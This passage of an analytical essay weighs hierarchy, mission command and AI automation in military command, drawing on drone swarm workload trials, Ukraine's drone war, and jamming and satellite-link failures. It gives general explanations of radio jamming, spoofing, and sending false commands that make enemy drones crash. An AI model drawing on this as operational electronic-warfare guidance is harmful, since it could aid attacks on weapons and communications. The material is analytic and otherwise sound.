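| Airspace block | Which aircraft may use a given area and height, and when | Whether the flight is worth making |
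| Coordinated fire line | Whether guns must ask before firing beyond the line | Whether the target is worth a shell |
| Standard order | What a commander must tell subordinates, and in which paragraph | The plan itself |
| Battle drill | What a squad does in the first seconds of an ambush | What to do after that |
| Shared doctrine | What a word such as "seize" obliges a unit to do | Which unit should do it |

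Boundaries reduce the coordination load most. *Not Just Arbitrary Lines* (Schoffer and Maness, 2025) explains how the U.S. Army's 1st Armored Division uses them. A brigade is responsible for the ground up to its forward boundary, the division for the ground from there to its own forward boundary, and the corps for everything beyond. Roughly, the brigade handles the current fight, the division the next one, and the corps the one after that. When a drone finds an enemy battery, the battery's position determines which headquarters deals with it. The headquarters that owns an area also clears fires, controls movement and recovers lost personnel there, so neighboring units know whom to call about any of these.

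Drawing the lines takes thought, because planners need to know how far each headquarters' weapons reach, how much ammunition it has, and whether its intelligence staff can process what its sensors collect. But they can make these decisions a day ahead, and a few such decisions replace hundreds they would otherwise have to make under fire.

Air forces keep aircraft apart in two ways. Under positive control, a controller identifies, tracks and talks to each aircraft. Under procedural control, everyone follows routes, heights and times published beforehand, usually in an order that lasts 24 hours. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, positive control reduces risk the most but uses a lot of resources, while procedural control suits airspace with little traffic. The coordinating altitude is itself a procedural measure that separates airspace users and marks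 where one controlling organization hands over to another. American joint doctrine has a great many such measures, and an appendix to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-52* covers seven families of them, from fire support lines to maritime defense.

Standard orders reduce questions and save time. The U.S. Army's *Training Battalions to Fight and Win in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) recommends that a brigade with three days before a battle use only the first 24 hours for its own plan and leave 48 for its subordinates. If battalions and then companies each use a third of the time left to them, platoons still get about 21 hours. If the brigade staff spent 60 hours perfecting its plan, all the units below it would have to share the remaining 12.

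Drills reduce the coordination load the most, because they remove deliberation. The Army has 14 battle drills, which its manual, quoted by Task & Purpose, describes as meant for use "without the application of a deliberate decision-making process". A squad that comes under fire returns fire and takes cover before anyone has chosen a course of action. In a sense, armies automated these decisions long ago through training instead of software, and doing so did not put sergeants in command of the army.

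### One person and a hundred robots

Boundaries and drills evolved for forces made of people, but the overload argument is about large numbers of machines. DARPA, which promoted mosaic warfare, also paid for one of the best tests of whether a single person can run them. Its OFFSET program put swarms of drones and ground robots into mock towns on American bases. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reported on one team's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that a single person can supervise a swarm of that size.

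On the main test days the team had about 80 to 90 real vehicles, most of them small commercial models, plus at least 30 simulated ones. The mission was to search the town for clues to a high-value target, then find and secure the target. Printed tags stood in for enemies, bombs and intelligence. Some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it.

The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the vehicles. Before each mission the team prepared a plan in phases, and the commander released the phases one at a time. The commander could also choose a preset tactic, for example by pointing at a building and selecting "Surveil". Software then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a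 Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

To measure workload, the team fitted the commanders with a chest strap and a microphone. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise into a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 reached that level, which is about 3 percent, or roughly half an hour in 17 hours. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and the team reported that the commanders still completed their missions.

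The number of robots was a poor guide to the commanders' load, which rose when the automation stopped working and a person had to do its job. On the day when distinguished visitors watched, one commander tried to get 91 real vehicles moving at once, and 16 percent of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. But the longest spell of overload came the next day, with only 30 vehicles, all of them simulated. The radio network had kept failing, and the commander was struggling with faulty software. The other commander recalled feeling "red lined" when having to pick each vehicle by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose.

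The evidence has serious limits. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to build the system and worked on the project since 2017. Their headsets left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload, probably the largest component, using an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter failed on every shift, and stress seems to have inflated the scores for physical effort. The printed tags that stood in for the enemy also could not adapt to the swarm's habits, as a real opponent could.

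The title "swarm commander" also somewhat overstates the role, which was mostly control, since a colleague often told the commander which building to search. The plays were automated control too, because software matched vehicles to tasks and steered them there. OFFSET therefore doesn't show that people can coordinate a hundred robots without much help from machines. It supports a claim more useful to skeptics, that one person can keep up with the remaining work once software handles the control of units. That claim removes the main premise of the case for automating command.

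The last shift happened to test a basic method of hierarchy, dividing responsibility by area. Both commanders worked at once, with 140 real vehicles available and later 50 simulated ones, and they split their part of the town into west and east sides. One commander's measured workload stayed below overload for the entire shift, and he said that sharing had lowered it. The other, whose workload nobody measured, felt busier, partly because it was hard to tell who had caused what near the dividing line. The same commander "largely ignored" a second team, which was running about 180 vehicles in the other half of the town.

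This is a small example of near-decomposability, including the trouble at the boundary. It covers one shift, with measurements from one person, so it illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

### Swarm size and workload since then

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can run with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drones, describes it as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form,

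fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If a drone works for ten minutes on an instruction that takes 30 seconds to give, one person can keep 20 drones busy. If each instruction goes to a group of ten, that person can keep 200 busy, which is why plays are so effective. If a fault stretches each interaction to five minutes, the same person can manage only two groups, or 20 drones.

Larger fleets can still strain their operators. *FleetScape* cites research in which operators lose track of the situation as they switch between individual drones and the mission's goals, and attributes this partly to displays that spread information across separate windows.

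*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope when a swarm changes size, as it would under enemy fire. In the study, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers reported its color and rated their effort. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell after larger increases and improved after larger decreases. People also tended to report more effort after a small decrease than when the number stayed the same, as though they were still tired from the larger swarm.

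This finding is only a minor concern for a force that regroups constantly. The viewers were online volunteers, and their task was to spot a missing dot, which a computer can do well. Hunt and colleagues say that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

Engineers have responded by adding layers of control. *GURU* (November 2026), which describes a system for supervising teams of aircraft, accepts that one person cannot choose every route, prevent every collision and repair every broken radio link. It also cites the overload in the OFFSET trials. It proposes a hierarchy in which software handles each aircraft while a person supervises the team, and it states that the aim is not to remove the human.

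### What fixed groups give up

Advocates of mosaic warfare can object that fixed boundaries remove its whole advantage, the freedom to recombine units. The concept deliberately makes distant pairs of units need to coordinate more often, and by the earlier arithmetic, the commander at the top gets a problem every ten seconds.

Recombination does have some value. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studied it with a game in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Suppose each side has strength 12 to divide among three battlefields. A side that can only move in blocks of four, and wants to cover every battlefield, must send 4, 4 and 4. An opponent made of single units can send 5, 5 and 2 and win two battlefields. Grana and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as forces grow,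 presumably because a large force can approximate any split even in blocks. But the advantage persists at any size when units have several capabilities and the battlefields respond to them differently.

The standard version of the game assumes that a force can be split and its pieces coordinated without any penalty. The result therefore shows the benefit of flexibility without subtracting the drawbacks of splitting and coordination. The game also leaves out the fact that enemies like to attack along fixed boundaries, where two neighbors may each assume that the other is watching.

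Armies already compromise by attaching a tank company to an infantry battalion for one operation and taking it back afterward. If units regroup every six hours, people make a burst of decisions each time and can get on with the fighting in between. Software could, and probably should, reduce the work of each regrouping so that it can happen more often. This is another argument for automating control while a person still sets the tasks.

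### When the procedure doesn't fit

Procedures also fail when events don't match them. In a large command-post exercise, the 1st Armored Division's planners expected to meet the enemy deep inside their assigned area, but the simulated enemy reached the first river crossing before them. The division's boundaries could not easily accommodate a battle so close to the start, which Schoffer and Maness say led to a 48-hour delay and considerable losses. They recommend agreeing beforehand on the conditions that will trigger a shift of the boundaries. This helps if planners anticipate the right conditions, but in the exercise they had misjudged where they would meet the enemy.

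Staffs can make procedures more rigid than necessary. The Army's manuals say a headquarters should change its cycle of meetings and reports as an operation develops, but Small Wars Journal describes units that read doctrine strictly and conclude they need a fixed cycle.

Small drones pose a more basic problem. Neither positive nor procedural control works well on them, because they are hard to detect and often cannot see and avoid other aircraft. The Air Force's advisory says existing doctrine is sound but lists questions that doctrine has not answered, such as whether a loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on a target) counts as an aircraft or as artillery fire, which determines who has to clear it. The advisory attributes the difficulty to potentially overwhelming numbers of enemy drones, which is close to what advocates of the overload argument say.

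A modest drop in the share of decisions that standard procedures cover can overload a commander. If a headquarters has 400 matters to settle in a day and procedures cover 95 percent of them, 20 reach the commander. If something new happens and procedures cover only 80 percent, 80 reach the commander, and each is harder to decide. Hierarchy is therefore least helpful in a crisis. It is unclear whether software would do better, since a situation that procedures don't cover may also be unlike anything the software has handled.

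### Smaller staffs

Some advocates of AI think the inherited hierarchy is itself the problem. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue that the American staff system dates from Napoleon's time and is too slow for war against an opponent such as China. They want smaller staffs that use AI agents to combine intelligence, assess threats and recommend actions. Of the three designs they examined, they found the one they call Adaptive the most effective and resilient. (The Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is an executive at the company Scale AI.)

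The skeptics' own arithmetic supports part of the case for automation. A staff of 500 contains 124,750 pairs of people, while a staff of 50 contains 1,225. A large staff spends much of its effort keeping its own sections informed about each other. In exercises, a far smaller cell using Maven has matched a larger one's output. A small headquarters is also harder to find and bomb.

But Jensen and Strohmeyer want to cut the staff, and they would keep experienced people on it to check the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. That requirement limits how small the staff can get. Twenty officers who depend on agents to do the work of 500 couldn't do that work by hand if the network went down, and after a few years they might not remember how. The OFFSET commanders were in trouble within minutes of losing their software, even though they had written some of it.

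### Failure that nobody sees

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, object that an AI-enabled kill chain would overload its officers. They compare these officers to Lucille Ball in the chocolate factory, who hides the chocolates she can't wrap in time. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and speeds up the conveyor belt. Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to approve decisions in bundles, defer to the machine, or quietly change its settings, while the military goes on believing that humans are in control. They conclude that machines able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable.

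They have some evidence for the behavior. An Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system that selected bombing targets in Gaza, recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". Another said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. There is a hint of the same thing in OFFSET. At one point on the visitors' day, the sensors estimated the commander's workload at about 61, which counted as overload, while the commander's own rating was 39. The sensors may have been picking up stress, but people evidently can't reliably judge when they have stopped coping.

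The objection also applies to procedures, because they too bundle many decisions into one approval. A commander who sends 60 drones to search a street approves 60 routes without reviewing any of them. That is harmless, because nobody needs a commander's judgment on which drone photographs the north wall. Approving 60 air strikes with one click is more dangerous, because each could kill the wrong people for a different reason. Hierarchy and procedure can relieve officers of routing decisions, but they do much less to relieve them of decisions about strikes.

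However, Hill and Gerras's assumption that nobody can slow the rate at which decisions arrive holds for a ship's crew with missiles coming in, but an attacker working through a list of buildings usually has more control. In Gaza, the attacker's own software produced the 36,000 waiting targets. A headquarters could limit how many targets it sends to each officer in an hour, just as air traffic managers delay some aircraft on the ground when too many are heading for one sector.

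## Mission command as an alternative to central orchestration by software

A headquarters can also reduce its officers' workload by leaving most decisions to subordinates. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over his subordinates' jobs and ends up with more tasks than he can do. More than a century before anyone proposed software as a solution to this overload, Moltke proposed giving fewer orders and leaving the details to the people on the spot.

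### Prussian origins

Mission command grew out of Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, after which reformers spent decades arguing about how to direct large armies. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces its doctrine to their realization that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Technology also made nineteenth-century battles so fast and spread out that nobody could run a whole one from the center, according to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in the Defence Horizon Journal. In the war of 1870 against France, Moltke's staff of no more than 70 officers directed about a million troops, according to Israel Defense's *The Art of Successful Command*. The German army wrote mission command into its regulations in 1888, and it became known as *Auftragstaktik*,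 or mission tactics.

American regulations of 1905 said that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". American officers have sometimes admired the German version of mission command more than its record justifies. Historians disagree about how consistently German officers practiced it, and the army that made it famous lost both world wars, largely for reasons that initiative by battalion commanders could not have fixed.

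### One order, step by step

Take an invented case. A division needs until six on Thursday evening to get across a river, and enemy tanks are approaching from the east. A brigade commander sends a battalion to protect the crossing. Under the Army's doctrine, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The brigade commander states the purpose, which is to keep the tanks out of range of the bridges until the division is across. This statement of intent should fit in a short paragraph, and the commander writes it personally.
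2. The order gives the battalion a task (block the highway at a certain crossroads by midnight), the resources to do it, and some limits. For example, the battalion must stay inside its boundaries and may not shell the village. The order also names the main effort, meaning the unit with first claim on support. Here it is the brigade making the crossing, so the battalion knows it may lose its artillery at a bad moment.
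3. The battalion commander chooses the method. The companies could dig in at the crossroads or ambush the tanks in the woods ten kilometers ahead of it.
4. The battalion commander sends the plan back, and the brigade commander checks that they mean the same thing.
5. During the fighting, the battalion reports what has changed and what it intends to do. It then goes ahead unless the brigade commander forbids it.

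The manual's best illustration of the fourth step is an exchange of letters from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and left him "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see his plan as soon as possible. Sherman replied that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant had not asked for that in his letter, so the reply showed that Sherman understood the campaign's purpose.

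Now suppose that at two in the morning the tanks leave the highway and head for a ford eight kilometers to the north, so holding the crossroads no longer protects anything. Under the manual, the battalion commander should consider whether moving would further the brigade commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. The battalion commander should radio first if there is time, but has a duty to act if there isn't or if nobody answers.

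Some operations allow much less freedom. The Army wants tighter control when several units must breach a minefield or cross a river together. In May 1940 the German columns moving through the Ardennes depended on a strict march timetable, but some commanders ignored their assigned routes. On the second morning their superior, Ewald von Kleist, blamed the resulting traffic jams on independent decisions by lower-level leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. Even the army best known for mission command sometimes needed orchestration, and scheduling software is well suited to managing that kind of traffic.

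### How much information has to travel

A central software planner could also have defended the crossing, by assigning every vehicle, drone and team itself. It would need different information.

| | Mission command | Central software planner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One paragraph | The same purpose, in a form the software can score |
| Friendly units | An hourly summary from the battalion | Position, fuel, ammunition and condition of every unit, all the time |
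| The enemy | Whatever the battalion can't see for itself | Every sighting by every unit |
| When the tanks turn north | A report that the battalion is moving | Fresh reports from every unit, then new instructions to each |

If the battalion has 60 vehicles, drones and teams, and each reports once a minute for 12 hours, the planner receives 43,200 reports. If it gives each unit a new instruction every half hour, it sends 1,440. Under mission command, the brigade and battalion exchange perhaps 20 messages in that time: an order, a plan, a dozen hourly summaries and a few reports of unexpected events. The battalion's own people talk to each other far more than that, but over short distances.

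Central planning is easier than the raw count suggests. At 200 bytes each, the 43,200 reports total less than nine megabytes, about as much as a few phone photos, so the volume hardly matters while the links work. A central planner will have more trouble getting information that nobody types into a database, such as the fact that one company hasn't slept for two days and its captain is close to breaking. On the other hand, the brigade commander who receives only 20 messages may never learn that the next battalion has two idle mortars.

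The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld turned this choice into a general theory in *Command in War* (1985). An organization that lacks the information its task requires can process more, or it can redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. If it does neither, it performs worse. Galbraith's four remedies fall into the same two categories. Van Creveld's history of command runs from the ancient world to Vietnam, and he found that commanders had always sought certainty and never attained it. He thought the forces of his own day, despite their electronics, were no closer to it than their predecessors.

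Van Creveld's judgment of the electronics is now four decades old. His two options also don't exclude each other, since an army can both buy Maven and delegate more. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of a U.S. Marine Corps manual that opens with his passage, treats detailed and mission command as two ends of a spectrum and says every commander will mix them. The history does show that reducing the need for information is a real option, which the overload argument tends to leave out.

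Central planning can also force everyone to work at the planner's pace. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* points out that the air tasking order, which tells American aircrews what to fly and when, ran on a 24-hour cycle in Vietnam. The cycle took 72 to 96 hours in the Gulf War of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999, even with much better computers. The wars differed in many ways, so computers may not have caused the slowdown, and tools like the winner of DASH-3 could shorten the cycle again.

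### Dispersion without automated command

The argument for mission command as an alternative is that if units can act on a purpose and on what they see around them, splitting a force into more units does not proportionally increase the number of decisions commanders at the top must make.

The Army's manual offers some historical support. In July 1943 winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever German or Italian forces they found, and the most alarmed German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. (The manual seems to have taken this account from a popular military website, and it reads that way.)

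The US VII Corps is better documented. It issued only 20 field orders in its European campaign of 1944–45, about two a month. In the spring of 1945 it helped to encircle the Ruhr, trapping nearly 350,000 German soldiers. When the commander of its leading division died in the fighting, the division resumed operations the next day. But the corps commander, J. Lawton Collins, visited his subordinates constantly and sent out a daily memorandum confirming what he had told them, so the 20 orders understate how much the corps communicated. Most of his staff had also served with him through almost the whole campaign, and the German army was collapsing.

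That kind of familiarity is a demanding requirement. The Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among its principles of mission command, and says that trust takes time to build and has few shortcuts. Mosaic warfare would constantly recombine units, so many commanders would be giving orders to strangers. According to the Army's manual, common doctrine and schooling give hastily assembled units a basic level of trust to work from. This shared training probably gives officers the same understanding of "block the highway", but a brigade commander is less likely to learn from it whether a particular major will abandon the crossroads too early.

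Subordinates also have to believe that an honest mistake won't end their careers. The manual tells commanders to support subordinates who make mistakes in good faith, but not those who are reckless or repeat the same mistake. Practice has lagged behind this doctrine. In an article published by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Stephen Townsend said that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere", and Army leaders complained that mandatory training had left junior leaders little chance to lead. An army can therefore publish the doctrine and still be unable to rely on it when its forces disperse.

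### Ukraine

Ukraine is the usual modern example. According to the Defence Horizon Journal article, observers inside and outside Ukraine credited its tactical edge in the first months of the 2022 invasion to mission command, which they contrasted with Russia's rigid top-down orders. Small Ukrainian units ambushed Russian columns on the roads to Kyiv with little direction from higher headquarters. This may have been partly out of necessity, since there was hardly time to write detailed orders.

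Later evidence is less favorable. In the 2023 counteroffensive, Ukrainian brigades mostly attacked with one or two companies at a time, partly because they lacked the trained staffs to coordinate larger attacks. In May 2025 Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Mechanized Brigade, publicly asked to leave his post, complaining of stupid tasks and needless deaths under generals he considered incompetent. Heavy losses probably made these problems worse, since many of the best-trained junior officers died or left the front with wounds, and some of their replacements had trained in the Soviet style.

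Organization was also a problem, because for years temporary headquarters directed brigades that came and went, and commanders had little chance to learn whom they could trust. In February 2025 Ukraine's commander in chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, announced a move to permanent corps. The reform is some evidence against mosaic warfare, since an army with long experience of recombining its brigades chose more stable groups.

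Drone video poses a deeper problem for mission command, which assumes that the person on the spot knows more than headquarters. Officers at Ukrainian headquarters often watch an assault live and tell squads by radio which trench to enter. Van Creveld described something similar in Vietnam, where an American company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade and division commanders above him. Van Creveld considered this a disease of command. In Ukraine it may save lives, because the officer watching the video can see a machine gun around the corner that the squad can't. When headquarters knows more than the squad, part of the case for delegating no longer holds.

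Ukraine also influences drone crews without giving them orders. Under a government scheme that grew in 2025, units earn points for strikes they can prove with video, such as 40 for destroying a tank, and spend the points on equipment. Officials can shift priorities by changing the points, while each crew still picks its own targets. But a crew may chase points when its neighbors need help with something that earns none.

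Practice evidently varies from brigade to brigade, and Western weapons and Russian mistakes make it hard to say how much decentralized command contributed. But the Ukrainian case still counts against the overload argument. A large, dispersed army that uses many drones has fought for years with people in command, and people are also responsible where its command is too centralized.

### AI as an aid to delegation

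Clark and colleagues worried that junior commanders without staffs would make bad decisions, but AI could give them something like a staff. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want software to condense the many reports going up the chain and to distill short guidance for the units below. They cite research finding that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. On this view, a captain should see the one armored column that matters and be free to deal with it.

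Matei and Reed's main working example is DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield management system, which includes an application that detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA exchanged data with 15 command systems from ten countries. This is impressive, but a compatibility test can't show whether captains who use the system take more initiative. Matei and Reed also concede that the visibility such a system provides could tempt senior leaders to supervise every tactical decision. Somebody also has to decide what a captain doesn't need to know. If software does the filtering, its designers should at least let the captain ask what it left out.

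### One model at every echelon

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Theo Lipsky, an Army captain who teaches at West Point, describes a different danger. He argues that if commanders at every level consult the same AI model, they centralize command in the model, regardless of the formal organization. Besides the danger of shared flaws, he worries that an army would lose the ingenuity of its subordinates, which is one reason to delegate to them.

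A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the enemy introduces a new kind of drone, and each of n battalions, thinking independently, has a probability p of finding a good countermeasure within a day. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 battalions independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a countermeasure on a given day, the chance that at least one finds it is about 88 percent, and the other 19 can then copy it. If all 20 follow one model instead, the army's chance is the same as the model's. A model that finds a countermeasure half the time is five times as likely to succeed as the average battalion, but relying on it alone lowers the army's chance that day from about 88 percent to 50 percent.

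Real battalions don't think independently, and a model that receives different local reports will not give every battalion the same advice. The army could also ask the model for 20 different ideas and have each battalion try one. So the army can avoid losing variety, but only if somebody sets out to preserve it.

Lipsky's case relies heavily on models inventing facts and sounding overconfident. Models have improved a lot since 2025, which weakens that part of his case. But the improvement makes the centralization worse, because officers have less reason to disagree with a better model's output. A lieutenant who fails after following the software has an excuse, but one who overrode it will have to explain why. Lipsky's remedies seem sound either way. He would teach officers to plan without AI before they plan with it, retest them throughout their careers, and give them deliberately faulty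 models in exercises, much as George Marshall's Infantry School gave its students bad maps.

### Giving intent to machines

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, would go further and treat the machine as a subordinate. They suggest that a soldier could tell an autonomous swarm the objective, its purpose, and any limits and preferences, then leave it to carry out the mission. The software might reply with the probability of success. This would work only if soldier and swarm shared enough reference points, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to build an inventory of them as data, much as officers now acquire them from map exercises and wargames.

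In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that mission command replace "meaningful human control", the usual demand in debates about autonomous weapons. They argue that direct human supervision loses much of the benefit of autonomy, and that a machine should instead act freely within a human commander's intent. Drawing on earlier work, they rate how well the principles of mission command carry over to machines. They judge that competence and risk acceptance carry over but mutual trust does not. For intent, orders, shared understanding and initiative, their answer is "yes and no", depending on how complicated the task is.

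Initiative is the hardest of these. Suppose a swarm of armed drones is holding the crossroads instead of the battalion, and the tanks turn north. A human commander would fail in their duty by staying put, but many safeguards exist to stop a machine from abandoning its orders because of its own reading of their purpose. If the designers forbid the swarm to leave, it will keep guarding an empty road, but if they allow it, the software will be choosing what to attack, which is automated command.

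A middle course, which Hepworth and colleagues credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt, borrows from the advance directives that patients sign about their medical care. The commander would authorize certain limited actions beforehand, such as moving to a ford but not firing near a village. This helps only if someone foresaw the need for the action.

It is also harder to establish trust in software than in a lieutenant. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that a track record works well for software that recognizes tanks, because a person can check the picture. Plans are harder to judge, since a plan may fail despite being the best one available or succeed by luck. This is also true of human plans, but a commander has usually been through the same schools as the lieutenant and can hold the lieutenant to account. The Army's rule is that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility.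 Hepworth and colleagues reply to critics that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. They are right, but investigators may struggle to trace that chain.

Mission command is therefore a weaker safeguard against automation than skeptics might hope. It leaves decisions to the person on the spot because that person is closer to events and can act without waiting for a reply, and both reasons apply equally to a capable machine on the spot. Automation would then spread upward from the lowest units. In the earlier hierarchy of 100 units, software that replaced only the bottom layer of commanders would remove 20 of the 25, even if nobody at the top was overloaded.

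## Jamming, broken links and central machine command

A machine close to the fighting can act on data from its own sensors, but a planning program at headquarters receives all its data over a communications link and has to send every decision back the same way. Contested communications, meaning links that an enemy jams, intercepts, spoofs or destroys, are therefore a serious problem for central machine command. Skeptics should use this argument carefully, though, because broken links are also one of the best reasons to put more autonomy into the weapons themselves.

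### What has to get through

A central planner needs constant reports on its own units and the enemy, and confirmation that its orders arrived. Written reports are small, but one second of drone video at two megabits per second uses as much capacity as 1,250 reports of 200 bytes each.

| Failure | How it happens | Effect on a central plan |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns out a radio link with noise | Units drop out, and their last reports go stale |
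| Interception | The enemy reads the messages or locates the transmitter | The enemy learns the plan or shells the sender |
| Deception | The enemy sends false messages or false navigation signals | The planner gives tasks to units that are somewhere else |
| Satellite loss | A company, a government or an enemy cuts the service | A whole region can go silent at once |
| Limited bandwidth | Units send more video than the link can carry | Reports arrive late or not at all |
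| Destroyed relay | A missile hits a ground terminal or a relay aircraft | Every unit that depends on the relay disappears |

Deception can do more damage than lost contact. A planner can tell when a unit has stopped reporting, but may not notice when false navigation signals cause a unit to report the wrong position.

Even ordinary message losses cause confusion. Suppose an order gets through 95 percent of the time, and so does the confirmation. The planning software receives no confirmation for nearly 10 percent of its orders. In about half of these cases the order never arrived, and in the rest the unit is already carrying it out. If the software sends a second unit, both may arrive at the same bridge, but if it doesn't, there may be no unit there at all. Sending every message three times would make this rare, but each transmission gives the enemy another chance to locate the sender.

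### How many links have to work

If each link works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a planner can reach all n units at a given moment is

pⁿ

| Each link works | All of a team of 5 | All 20 units | All 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% of the time | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 80% of the time | 33% | 1% | practically never |

If each link works 95 percent of the time, a plan that needs all 100 units in contact at once will almost never have them, but one that needs only a team of five usually will.

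The model overstates one weakness of central planning, because a good planner does not need to reach every unit. With each link still 95 percent reliable, the chance of reaching at least 90 of the 100 units is about 99 percent. Broken links would rarely disrupt software that can plan around a few missing units, as any competent staff does.

It is also too generous because real links don't fail independently. If all 100 units depend on one relay that works 95 percent of the time, the planner can reach nobody for the other 5 percent, or 72 minutes a day. An enemy who can destroy or jam the relay will choose when those minutes fall, presumably to coincide with an attack. How the failures cluster therefore matters more than the average failure rate.

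### Jamming in Ukraine

A jammer works by being louder than the operator. In open air, ignoring differences in antennas, the strength of the jamming relative to the operator's signal at the drone is

J/S = (Pⱼ/Pₛ) × (dₛ/dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the drone. If the two have equal power, and the drone is ten kilometers from its operator and one kilometer from the jammer, the jamming is 100 times as strong as the signal. The operator can respond by hopping between frequencies. A jammer that has to cover 50 channels at once puts only a fiftieth of its power into each, which cuts the advantage from 100 to two.

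In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" explains jamming by comparing it to music. The crudest method is like using a very large speaker. A subtler one is like playing a second rapper at the same speed as the first, so that the listener can't separate the words. His unit has also posed as a drone's operator to send false commands. For a time, it could command a Russian drone to disconnect and reconnect, and the drone would fail to reconnect and fall to the ground.

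Jamming brings down a lot of drones. By its own count, one Ukrainian regiment suppressed 696 Russian drones in 19 days, or about 37 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. *Engines of war* cites an estimate by RUSI, a London defense institute, that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view strike drones, which operators steer by video feed, fail to reach their targets. Some of those failures are due to pilot error or hard-to-reach targets rather than jamming.

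Jamming also affects weapons with no operator if they navigate by satellite. Ukraine's armed forces gave RUSI researchers figures for GMLRS, an American guided rocket. Nearly 70 percent hit their targets in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Electronic warfare was a significant cause of the decline, alongside better Russian air defenses.

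Schwennesen finds in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links "has not broken Ukraine's small-drone ecosystem", partly because Russian jammers are much better at making noise than at systematic deception. He considers the video feed more vulnerable than the control links.

Many units have replaced the radio with a cable. A fiber-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it that carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that such drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is the best evidence against the idea that jamming must lead to autonomy, because the National Guard had a severe jamming problem and its main solution kept a person at the controls. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, and the cable can snag.

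Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". The mosaic warfare report by Clark and colleagues describes the same pattern in the Second World War, when Germany and the Allies kept introducing radio and radar aids for bombers and submarine hunters, and each one stayed useful for less time than the one before. A planner that works well with this month's links may therefore have to work with much worse ones next month.

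### One satellite service for a whole army

Ukraine also depends heavily on links that neither it nor Russia controls. SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, and its military version, Starshield, connect Ukrainian headquarters, vehicles and many longer-range drones.

On the morning of October 14, 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that drones with Starshield terminals were losing their connections above 160 kilometers an hour. The next day the threshold fell to 60–80 kilometers an hour, and a day later it rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that some drones lost their connections for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometers an hour, long enough to fly 300 to 670 meters with nobody steering them. Crews could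 slow down to keep the link, but that made the drones easier to shoot down. At least one unit canceled missions.

Yevhen Karas commands the 413th regiment, which claimed the 696 Russian drones. "Some missions failed, and we lost drones because communications were cut off," he said in AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026).

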